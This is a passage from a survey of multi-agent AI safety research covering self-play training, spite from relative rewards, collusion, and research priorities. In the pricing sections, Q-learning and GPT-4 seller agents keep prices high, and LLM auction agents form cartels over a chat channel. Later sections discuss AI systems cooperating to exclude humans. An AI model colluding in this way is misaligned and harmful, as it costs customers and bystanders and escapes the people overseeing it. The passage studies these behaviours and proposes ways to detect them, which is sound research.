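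The six stages depended on the training conditions. Only two stages appeared when the number of boxes and the starting positions were fixed and there were no walls. Training runs that used small batches of experience never reached the ramp defence. Baker and colleagues say that the game probably has no further stages, so it shows that competition can produce several unplanned strategies, but not that it can keep producing them indefinitely.

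The skills also transferred poorly. The researchers gave the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world and trained them further on each. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks than agents that started from scratch or had trained to explore. They learned one of the other two, building a shelter around an object, slightly more slowly than agents with no experience, even though they had built shelters for millions of episodes. The researchers suggest that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be easy to reuse.

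### Self-play in language models

Language models are a better test of whether competition produces general skills, because researchers can check whether a model that practises games gets better at mathematics. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. One model played both sides and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

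| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three models with "Base" in their names had little or no training in answering questions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two already had such training and gained 2.0 and 1.4. Part of the larger gains may therefore come from learning to produce a usable answer. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won tic-tac-toe less often than a player that moved at random (17.5% against 24.5%), which suggests that it often failed to make a legal move. But this can't explain everything, since self-play also beat imitation, which should teach the same habits.

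Training against an opponent that improves seems to have helped with reasoning. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on the reasoning tests than a model whose opponent also improved. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses.

Self-play could also destroy a skill. Some positions in a game are better than others, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, so a win partly reflects luck. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average result for each position. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within a couple of hundred training steps and gave only its moves, and its scores on the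 reasoning tests fell. Losing the written reasoning would also remove the kind of evidence Yadav and colleagues used when they read o3's written thoughts to judge whether it was unwilling to help.

### Attempts to reproduce the gains

In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base with the method's official code. The trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of math competition problems, while the untrained model scored 50%. Liu and colleagues had originally reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The drop in the rerun is only two problems out of 40, but the gap between its 45% and the original 61.6% is harder to dismiss.

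Feng and colleagues had an interest in a weak result for SPIRAL because they were proposing a rival method. They argue that a model can win with rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which are useless outside the game. Their method uses GPT-4 to rate how abstract the reasoning is and how well it develops during the game, and gives more weight to games with high ratings. This raised the AMC-23 score to 60%, but it relied on a stronger model's judgement as extra supervision.

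Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, separated the effect of self-play from that of imitation. They trained four models to imitate a larger model playing games, then added self-play. They did this once with the three SPIRAL games and once with a larger collection that included 26 new games written by a language model. The table shows averages over 13 reasoning tests.

| Model | Before | Three games: imitation | Three games: plus self-play | Larger collection: imitation | Larger collection: plus self-play |
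|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, and self-play added between 0.2 and 2.8 points. SPIRAL had no imitation stage, so this is not an exact replication, and imitation left less for self-play to improve here. When Qwen3-4B-Base imitated the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems, it scored 60.8, about the same as with the three games. Imitating the games without the written reasoning lowered its score to 28.8, so the benefit came from the reasoning rather than the moves.

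Li and colleagues raised the score after imitation from 59.1 to 63.5 by training on 23 kinds of game instead of 4, with the same amount of data.

Multi-agent training can thus give language models some general skill, but the evidence for a large effect comes mainly from models with little earlier training, and one of the reruns did not reproduce that effect. All the models in these experiments were also small by current standards. It is uncertain whether self-play would add anything to a leading model, which has already trained on huge numbers of reasoning problems.

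### When competition rewards spite

Competition can also affect what agents want. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for its lead over a rival, so that it maximises

$$u_i = r_i - r_j.$$

An act that lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the rival's by 3 raises this reward by $-1 + 3 = 2$, so the agent learns to do it even though both end up worse off. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, an agent with this goal has a spite weight of $s = 1$, so an even split is the only settlement both sides would accept.

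Relative rewards also remove the incentive to cooperate that reciprocity creates. In ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a constant defector finishes 5 points ahead but earns less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating. An agent rewarded for its lead rather than its total score should therefore defect.

Researchers do use such rewards. In *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience* (2024), a learner plays a Prisoner's Dilemma of, for example, 200 rounds and gets a reward for finishing with more points than its opponent. The experiments tested which opponents teach the learner most, and practice against tit-for-tat alone was enough. With the usual payoffs, the learner could beat tit-for-tat 204 to 199 by always defecting, although mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600.

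Selection can have the same effect even if each agent's reward is its own score. Suppose a developer keeps agents that score above the average of the others. In a population of $N$, an act that costs the agent $c$ and one rival $h$ improves its relative position by

$$\frac{h}{N-1} - c.$$

With $c = 1$ and $h = 3$, this is +2 for two agents, zero for four and negative for more than four. Comparing each agent with many others therefore weakens selection for spite, unless the spiteful act harms all of them. It may also not help if the developer keeps only the top scorer, because harming the closest rival can still decide who wins. This is consistent with the simulations of Huynh and colleagues, where selection favoured the least generous model only in the smaller population.

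The language-model experiments used only games in which one side's win is the other's loss. This is natural in tic-tac-toe but odd in a negotiation, where trades are usually meant to benefit both sides. If the winner is whoever gains more, a model that accepts a trade worth 1 to itself and 3 to its partner loses the game. A model trained this way might learn to refuse good deals. The main results of the three studies concern reasoning, knowledge and programming, so they don't show whether this happened.

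### Finding and removing such conditions

Clifton proposes identifying and removing training environments that reward spite and similar preferences, without making the agents less competitive. The proposal draws on models from evolutionary game theory in which selection favours spite or aggression towards outsiders. Clifton also warns that an AI system could acquire such preferences by generalising badly from human judgements, for instance by copying a bias that people would reject on reflection. Removing those environments would not prevent this, so Clifton also suggests methods for detecting conflict-prone behaviour and training against it.

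The proposal depends on two claims, that relative rewards produce spite in training and that the spite persists when the rewards change. The first follows almost directly from the definition of relative reward, since an agent can raise its own reward by lowering its opponent's score. The envious agents of Hughes and colleagues illustrate this only partly. They learned to give up some of their own reward to fine others, but the fines also protected the orchard. The second claim is less certain. A model might learn to beat its opponent in games and still bargain generously elsewhere, as a chess player can.

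Some experiments have tested what happens when a reason for conflict is removed. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied a self-interested agent that could mislead a cooperative team through its messages. When the agent had its own half of the map to cover and no longer competed with the team, it did not learn to send misleading messages. Results were less reassuring in the survival game of *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023). In one version, killings almost disappeared as training went on. In another, the agents had no clear reason to compete and did not seek each other out, but they almost always attacked an opponent within range. Perhaps attacking reduced their reward too little for training to remove the behaviour.

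Training partners also affect what agents learn, even when the rewards stay the same. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents learned to extort a fixed partner that adapted to them, but learned to cooperate when they trained with a varied mixture of partners. A developer might therefore be able to reduce harmful conduct by changing the training partners without changing the game.

To test Clifton's proposal directly, researchers could train some agents to maximize their own score and others to maximize their lead over a rival, in the same game and with the same opponents. Both groups would then play a new game in which only their own score counts and they can give up points to harm another player. If the agents trained to maximize their lead still did so, their spite would have persisted after the incentive for it was gone. Researchers could then repeat the training but switch some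 of these agents to the own-score reward halfway through, to see whether the spite fades and whether the agents can still defend themselves against a determined rival.

### Warnings and recipes

Experiments like hide-and-seek can reveal dangerous strategies while they are still confined to simulation. But finding no such strategy is weak evidence of safety. Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after the ramp defence, so a team that stopped training at 200 million episodes would have missed it.

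Scores are also a poor way to detect new capabilities. In SPIRAL, the model won 50–52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training, even as it improved. Baker and colleagues noticed new strategies by tracking how far boxes and ramps moved and which ones the agents locked, but this method works only if researchers already know roughly what to look for.

Better checks on the environment would catch some problems. In *GameSmith*, a second language model rewrites each new game from its description, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes in test play. This catches programming errors but would miss a rule that works as written and has consequences nobody foresaw, such as the trap in the food game.

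This research also helps people build more capable systems. The 2019 paper on autocurricula presented them as a possible route to greater intelligence, and three of its four authors later helped write the agenda of Dafoe and colleagues. Critch predicted in 2020 that MARL would grow as a source of training curricula. SPIRAL's code is public, and its funders include both the Cooperative AI Foundation and the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

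The contribution to capabilities looks modest so far, at no more than 3 points for models that had already learned to reason from a larger model. It could grow now that language models can write the games. The test for lasting spite would add much less to capabilities, because a first version would need only small networks playing simple matrix games, and nobody would have to make those networks better at anything else.

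## The risk that cooperation between AI systems works against humans

Removing the training conditions that reward spite would make it easier for AI systems to cooperate with each other. That is good for people only if the cooperation doesn't harm them. When firms cooperate to fix prices, for example, their customers pay more.

### A loss outside the game

Add a bystander to the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. The bystander makes no moves, but loses 6 if both players cooperate.

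| Outcome | The players get | The bystander gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One defects | 5 and 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | −6 | 0 |

If two AI systems learn to cooperate in this game, each system's payoff rises from 1 to 3. Together they gain 4, but the bystander loses 6, so the total payoff falls by 2.

The agents' training does not account for the bystander's loss. An ordinary learner's updates depend on its own reward. LOLA and Advantage Alignment also use the co-player's reward, and training on the collective return uses every player's. If cooperation gave the bystander 6 instead of taking 6 away, the agents would receive the same updates and learn the same policies. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the players' payoffs alone whether training has produced welcome cooperation or collusion.

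A designer could make the agents care about the bystander by adding $v$ times the bystander's payoff to each agent's reward. Suppose the players have also signed the contract described earlier, under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2.5. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth $3 - 6v$ and defecting is worth 2.5, so an agent defects once $v$ exceeds 1/12. One player then cooperates and the other defects, each gets 2.5, and the bystander loses nothing. This is the best outcome for the three of them together, but a researcher who measured only the players' total return would see it drop from 6 to 5. The designer also has to know that the bystander exists and how much each outcome harms them.

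### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

Two shops that sell similar goods face much the same dilemma as the players. Each earns more by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do so, and customers pay more if neither does. Economists have studied whether pricing algorithms learn not to undercut each other, which makes pricing the best-measured case of AI systems cooperating against outsiders.

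Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units per potential customer when the prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the sellers met only once, each would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. A single owner of both shops would charge about 1.92.

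The sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table estimating how much profit each action will bring in each situation, with later profits discounted. After every period, the algorithm moves one entry towards the profit just received plus the discounted value of the best entry for the new situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. There were 15 possible prices, so each table had $15 \times 15 \times 15 = 3{,}375$ entries. The algorithms started by setting prices at random and experimented less over time. They were given no information about the market and could not communicate.

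The researchers measured the sellers' profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a single owner would earn. Profits settled at 70–90% across a wide range of learning settings, and at 85% in the main one. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

Among pairs that settled on a shared price, the most common price was about 1.78. The demand formula implies that at this price the two sellers gain about 0.20 per potential customer compared with competitive prices. Customers lose about 0.27 by the standard measure for this kind of demand. The ratio of gain to loss is roughly the same as the ratio of 4 to 6 in the bystander example.

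To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other typically responded by cutting its own price, for example by about 13% from 1.78. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

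Algorithms that could not remember the last period's prices earned little more than competitive profits, much as independent learners without memory come to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One period of memory was apparently enough for selfish learners to learn to reciprocate, a result that researchers would have counted as a success in a gridworld.

The sellers learned very slowly, though. In one typical setting they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years if prices change daily. Prices began to rise much earlier, but the researchers presented the result as a proof of concept.

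### Whether punishment holds the prices up

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the experiment and again found high prices. It also confirmed that cutting the price for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible strategy it calculated against each trained seller raised profits by 17.5% on average. The paper concludes that prices stay high because the algorithms never try the more profitable strategies, not because punishment makes every deviation unprofitable.

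The original study found very little scope for exploiting the algorithms, with an average loss from failing to play a best reply of no more than 1.2% in any setting. The two papers may be measuring different things. If the original study's figure is the loss from a single poor choice, a loss of about 0.9% repeated every period would add up to roughly 17.5% at the study's discount factor of 0.95.

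The coordination was also specific to each pair. In the 2026 paper, coordination fell by 80% when sellers from separate training runs were paired and could no longer learn. Private conventions caused the same kind of failure in Hanabi.

Other algorithms produce different results. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern learning method that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. In the simulations that reached high prices, reward and punishment usually discouraged undercutting. Where they did not, the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. By contrast, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices forever without any punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes learners that reached high prices while storing too little information to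 make threats.

Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, because sellers that merely fail to optimise would probably not last long in a real market. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses it for any prices above the competitive level, and quotes the argument that such prices harm consumers whatever strategies produce them. The distinction matters to regulators because a remedy that works by disrupting punishment would not lower prices that don't depend on punishment.

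It is uncertain how far these results apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It also describes work in which collusion disappeared when the sellers experimented enough, or when policies were moved from the training environment to a market. But there is some field evidence of harm. *Learning to Charge More* cites a finding that pricing software raised the margins of petrol stations only in markets with more than one station. If the increase had come only from better estimates of what drivers would pay, margins should have risen at isolated stations too.

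### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into essentially the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine. The agents could not exchange messages.

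The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to significantly higher prices, sometimes higher than a single owner would have charged, and to profits close to the maximum. A firm could therefore raise its prices by choosing a harmless-looking phrase, without anyone intending to collude.

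To test whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, but worry about price wars probably isn't the whole explanation for the agents' prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, although some agents may have expressed the same worry in other words.

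GPT-4 is now an old model, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for the more capable GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. This is compatible with the finding of Tewolde and colleagues that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas, because those games were played only once, whereas sellers who meet repeatedly have a selfish reason to keep prices up.

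Other experiments have found collusion in different kinds of market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to produce, and divided the market among themselves. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. One agent wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". The auction's instructions told each agent to act purely as a profit-maximising execution algorithm, which may have made the models less likely to consider whether price-fixing was acceptable.

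The chat channel matters legally because, according to *Learning to Charge More*, high prices that arise without communication are generally lawful in the United States. The paper also reports that the cases that have reached American courts so far involved agreements between people. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. Algorithms that coordinate without communicating can cost customers just as much without breaking the law.

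### From high prices to losing control

Price-fixing is a modest harm compared with the catastrophes that motivate AI safety research. The wider worry is that skills developed for cooperation are dual-use, meaning they can also be used to cause harm. Dafoe and colleagues describe three forms of this problem.

Cooperation can exclude others. Criminals use reputation systems to trade with strangers, and greater unity within one country can endanger its rivals. Cooperation can also undermine competition that serves the public, as when students share answers during an exam.

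The skills that help agents cooperate also help them coerce and deceive. An agent that understands what others want can find their weak points, one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, and one that can recognise honest messages can tell which lies would be convincing.

Coercion and cooperation can be hard to separate, because punishment often sustains cooperation, and competition between groups encourages cooperation within them. A legal contract, for example, works partly because the parties accept punishment if they break it. Training that removed all of an agent's ability to punish would also remove the reciprocity that protects it from exploitation.

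The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, adds opponent shaping to the list of dual-use skills. It warns that the ability to strongly influence others would make a misaligned system much more dangerous, and acknowledges that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion. The bystander example shows why, because the distinction there depends on the effect on someone whose payoff isn't in the game.

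Critch considers cooperation between separately trained agents the most useful part of MARL for preventing extinction, because it could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of machines. But he warns that it could also help those fleets collude "at the exclusion of humans", and that machines that are faster than people and better at cooperating could gradually replace them.

Cooperation between AI systems could work against humans without any hostility or secret plan. Suppose a supply deal is worth 10, and negotiating it costs 1 between two AI agents but 4 between an AI agent and a person. A firm run by AI agents then gains more from dealing with another such firm, unless a human-run supplier offers terms better by at least 3. Human-run firms have to accept worse terms or hand their negotiations to AI agents. Each decision makes commercial sense, but together these decisions push people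 out of the negotiations that run the economy.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued in reply to Critch that if the alignment of individual systems is flawed, it might be better for them to be bad at coordinating. Suppose that good coordination between aligned systems would prevent a conflict that does people 10 units of harm, but that good coordination between misaligned systems would let them exclude people, doing 90 units of harm. Better coordination then helps people on average only if the systems are more than 90% likely to be aligned.

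Poor coordination between misaligned systems wouldn't be safe either, because their fights could harm people. If those fights would leave people worse off by 40, coordination between misaligned systems makes things worse by 50 instead of 90, and the threshold falls to about 83%. The argument depends on how likely alignment is to fail, and on whether people would suffer more from a war between misaligned systems or from an agreement between them. Nobody has good estimates of either.

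### How well the replies hold up

One reply is that AI systems will acquire these skills whether or not anyone studies cooperation. *Cooperative AI*, a post by a Cooperative AI Foundation employee, agrees that the skills are potentially dangerous but says that other parts of AI research are already developing them. The post offers no evidence for this, but the pricing experiments do. Calvano and colleagues used a standard algorithm from 1989, and Fish and colleagues used a commercial language model that they had not trained.

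However, research on cooperation may still add to this risk. Piche and colleagues, for example, got lasting reciprocity from language models only by adding the Advantage Alignment term. A clever rival could also exploit the Q-learning sellers, and they coordinated badly with unfamiliar partners. These weaknesses might limit the harm such sellers could do, but research on cooperation tries to fix both. Sellers trained to resist exploitation and to work with strangers might well form sturdier cartels, and researchers could test this in the same simulated market.

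Another reply, which Dafoe and colleagues propose as a hypothesis, is that it is good on balance if everyone gets better at cooperating. They give three reasons. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so harm to outsiders is only a secondary effect. Second, improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when all sides make them, as with nuclear deterrence. Third, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones throughout evolution and history.

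The outcome in the bystander example depends heavily on how widely the skill of cooperating is shared. If the bystander could also make binding agreements, they could pay the players a total of 5 to keep defecting. The players would get 3.5 each and the bystander would lose 5 instead of 6, so all three would prefer this to mutual cooperation. The total would return to 2, its level before the players learned to cooperate. But the bystander would still be 5 worse off than before, because they would in effect be paying the players not to harm them. Even this deal would be hard to arrange for thousands of customers who each lose a little.

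The argument about coercion has the same weakness, since improvements cancel out only if both sides make them. Training AI systems to understand and influence others does not automatically give people the same skills. Of the three arguments, only the historical one is based on evidence, and that evidence shows that larger groups tended to outcompete smaller ones, not that outsiders benefited.

Researchers could also favour the kinds of cooperation that include people, an approach known as differential development. Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Two candidates are communication that the receiver is free to ignore and contracts that all parties sign, as opposed to commitments that one party imposes. These suggestions are plausible, but they protect only those who take part. For example, two sellers could voluntarily sign a contract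 that harms their customers.

Research on human partners offers some indirect support for this approach. Methods such as Fictitious Co-Play improved cooperation with people, which would make it easier to include a human in the supply deal example. But they also improved cooperation with unfamiliar artificial agents, so AI systems may still cooperate better with each other than with people. A more direct test would add a bystander to a game such as Cleanup and report the bystander's losses alongside the players' return. Researchers could then see whether any training method produces cooperation that doesn't harm outsiders.

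The best-supported reply is that researchers have to study collusion to detect it. According to *Cooperative AI*, the foundation prioritized grants for methods of detecting and preventing collusion between AI models. The pricing studies have already produced two usable tests: forcing a price cut and replacing an agent's notes. *Learning to Charge More* mentions a statistical audit that regulators could run on the data that pricing algorithms collect, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) is about reducing collusion between language models.

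Further study has also shown that these tests have limits. The forced price cut made the Q-learning sellers look much harder to exploit than they were. A regulator who looked only for punishment would clear sellers that had settled on high prices without using punishment.

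## How researchers set priorities and which questions they neglect

Researchers who spend a year improving tests for collusion cannot spend that year studying spite, bargaining or human partners. To choose between such projects, they need some estimate of how much each would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In November 2020, Critch published estimates of this kind for ten areas of AI research, including MARL.

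### Critch's scores for ten areas

Critch scored each area out of 10 for helpfulness, educational value and neglect, and called the scores entirely subjective. Helpfulness is how much new work in the area helps "existential safety", which means preventing AI from causing harm at least as bad as human extinction. Educational value is how much people learn about that risk by working in the area. Neglect is higher for areas that get less attention than Critch thinks they should.

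| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| MARL | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
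| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gives multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) a score of only 2 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger society. He gives it 6 for educational value because researchers see firsthand how hard it is to make several agents behave well together. He thinks most existential risk from AI comes from the complexity of multi-agent systems and from people underestimating that complexity.

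Critch's score of 2 describes typical work in the field. He was more hopeful about projects that get agents to cooperate after separate processes have trained them for "competitive" ends, by which he means partly but not completely conflicting goals. He also wanted the agents to be able to communicate. This set-up best represents AI systems from different institutions, whose owners won't train them together or give them a shared reward. But he worried that even this work could help machines displace people.

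The high scores depend on a view about how technical research affects politics. Critch expects the public and governments to demand that AI systems have certain properties, such as fairness. A company can resist such a demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it, but that is harder to claim once researchers have published a method.

Computational social choice studies algorithms that turn many people's preferences into a group decision, as a voting rule does. Critch's argument for it has several steps:

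1. Once developers can align very powerful systems with individual users, they will face strong pressure to sell them, so many people and firms will have them.
2. The resulting economy will be too complex and too fast for people to monitor.
3. Other algorithms will therefore have to hold these systems to account, and someone must specify what those algorithms should enforce.
4. If people leave that specification to future AI systems, they will find it hard to check whether the answer is reasonable.

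Interpretability research tries to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to people. Critch thinks its most important use may be to stop institutions that rely heavily on AI from becoming opaque to one another, since opacity makes cooperation harder. Such opacity is a case of the private information problem in bargaining. Interpretability researchers could therefore make war between two AI-reliant states less likely without training two agents together.

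### Disagreement over the ranking

Christiano commented that he would have ordered the areas differently, though he had not thought deeply about it. He was struck by the large gap Critch saw between social choice and other areas, including MARL. He suspected that most of the post's unusual views came from unusual estimates of how large various risks are.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch thinks companies roughly wait until a product meets a fixed standard, such as 99% reliability. Better research would then lead a company to release an agent sooner, but the agent would be no more reliable, which is one reason for the low score for robustness. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, research that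 makes reliability easier to achieve might lead it to release a product with 7 for reliability and 3 for speed instead of 5 for each. Depending on which view is right, better methods for cooperation in MARL could make fleets of agents safer or mainly let companies deploy them earlier.

Another commenter, Sammy Martin, wanted researchers to study reinforcement learners from the perspective of social choice, which would combine an area that Critch gave a 2 with one he gave a 7. Such work might show that AI systems coordinate differently from people and firms. If experiments on social dilemmas revealed a damaging kind of coordination that a particular regulation could prevent, governments would have a reason to adopt that regulation, which they would not have arrived at from general principles of good governance. Christiano agreed that it was too early to say whether AI would need different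 rules.

The pricing experiments are a good example of Martin's point. Simulated sellers reached high prices without exchanging messages, but American law on price-fixing mostly targets agreements between people.

### Small fields and large fields that rarely ask about safety

Critch expected MARL to keep growing, but thought the field unlikely to become more "civic-minded" unless arguments like his changed how its researchers think. So the forecast of 0 for its neglect in 2030 doesn't mean that researchers will have studied its safety questions well.

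MARL is more like a field that produces 2,000 papers a year, 1% of them about safety, than one that produces 20, all about safety. Both fields produce 20 safety papers, but a newcomer to the smaller one can influence its direction, though they may have to build every tool from scratch. In the larger field, newcomers can use existing environments and algorithms and work with experienced colleagues, but they add almost nothing by writing another paper of the usual kind. Research on Overcooked has the same problem on a smaller scale, since nearly all the papers on coordination with new partners keep the kitchen fixed.

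Critch had trouble scoring how neglected human-robot interaction was in 2020. He gave it a 4 because he wanted nearly all AI researchers to move towards it, but said he would have given it a 3 based on its size alone. He also considered fairness a popular subject in which few people worked on the safety of society as a whole.

### Recommendations from 2022 and 2025

Martin returned to the question of priorities with Clifton and DiGiovanni in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which set out the conditions for such work to matter and ended with the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). They tentatively favoured research on how aligned systems and their overseers should bargain, and on where conflict-seeking preferences such as spite come from.

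Clifton and colleagues favoured work on bargaining only where it can't wait. They would leave most questions to aligned AI assistants, which may later do this research much faster than people can now, and concentrate on early mistakes that nobody could reverse, such as a catastrophic commitment.

One argument for working on AI systems' preferences is that it might help even if alignment fails. Developers can predict that making two systems compete in training favours spite, and can remove the competition, without knowing what else the systems will come to want. They would have to do this early, because once a system has formed its own aims and behaves well only to get through training, changing the rewards may no longer change what it wants.

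Clifton and colleagues also wanted researchers to measure how language models behave in situations that call for cooperation, and to study the feedback people give AI systems in conflicts. They acknowledged that ordinary alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, covered a wider range of dangers. The 44 authors include Clifton and several people who built the early gridworld experiments, such as Leibo, Hughes and Foerster. They distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete. They also describe seven factors that can lead to these failures:

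- information asymmetries, when some agents know things that others don't;
- network effects, when a small change in how agents are connected changes how the whole group behaves;
- selection pressures, when training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, when agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops;
- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, when a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has;
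- multi-agent security, meaning new kinds of attack and vulnerability.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which two GPT-3.5 models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. The ordinary models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When the researchers trained one model on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules, which require drivers to yield to opposite sides, the pair failed in 31 of 40. The report still treats miscoordination as a problem that should ease as AI systems get better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion could get worse. If that is right, research on private conventions, such as the work on Hanabi, matters most for the near future and for decisions that leave no time to communicate.

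Researchers can't set priorities from the categories alone because they are too broad. "Conflict" covers any outcome in a mixed-motive game that the agents could have improved for someone without making anyone worse off, so it includes both a failed sale and a war.

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing systems together instead of in isolation, developing ways to reduce the risks, and learning from other fields, such as the regulation of financial markets. One proposal is to take MARL methods in which agents reward or penalise one another and apply them to the most capable models.

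### Where funding has moved

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gave applicants more specific descriptions of the research it wanted than in earlier years. In June 2026, the foundation joined Google DeepMind, Google.org, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British government's research agency ARIA in a larger call for proposals. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for four areas:

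- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces;
- the science of how large groups of agents behave and fail;
- secure systems for identity, reputation and commitment;
- ways to monitor and control groups of agents after deployment.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a project can receive up to $1 million over one or two years, and the total funding would cover ten projects at that maximum. One criterion is whether companies are unlikely to solve the problem because of a market or incentive failure.

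The funding call's research areas are further from gridworlds than the 2020 agendas were. They concern many agents with different owners, and how people can understand, secure and supervise them. None focuses on learning algorithms that make agents cooperate, although such a project could fit under the areas on test environments or commitment. The call is better evidence of what funders want than of what MARL researchers do, and its deadline passed only in August 2026.

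Similar priorities appear in other funding calls and posts. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security covers institutions that use AI systems' unusual ability to make commitments. In July 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a post on how to run competitions without spiteful incentives, followed in September by a memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI.

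### Differential development

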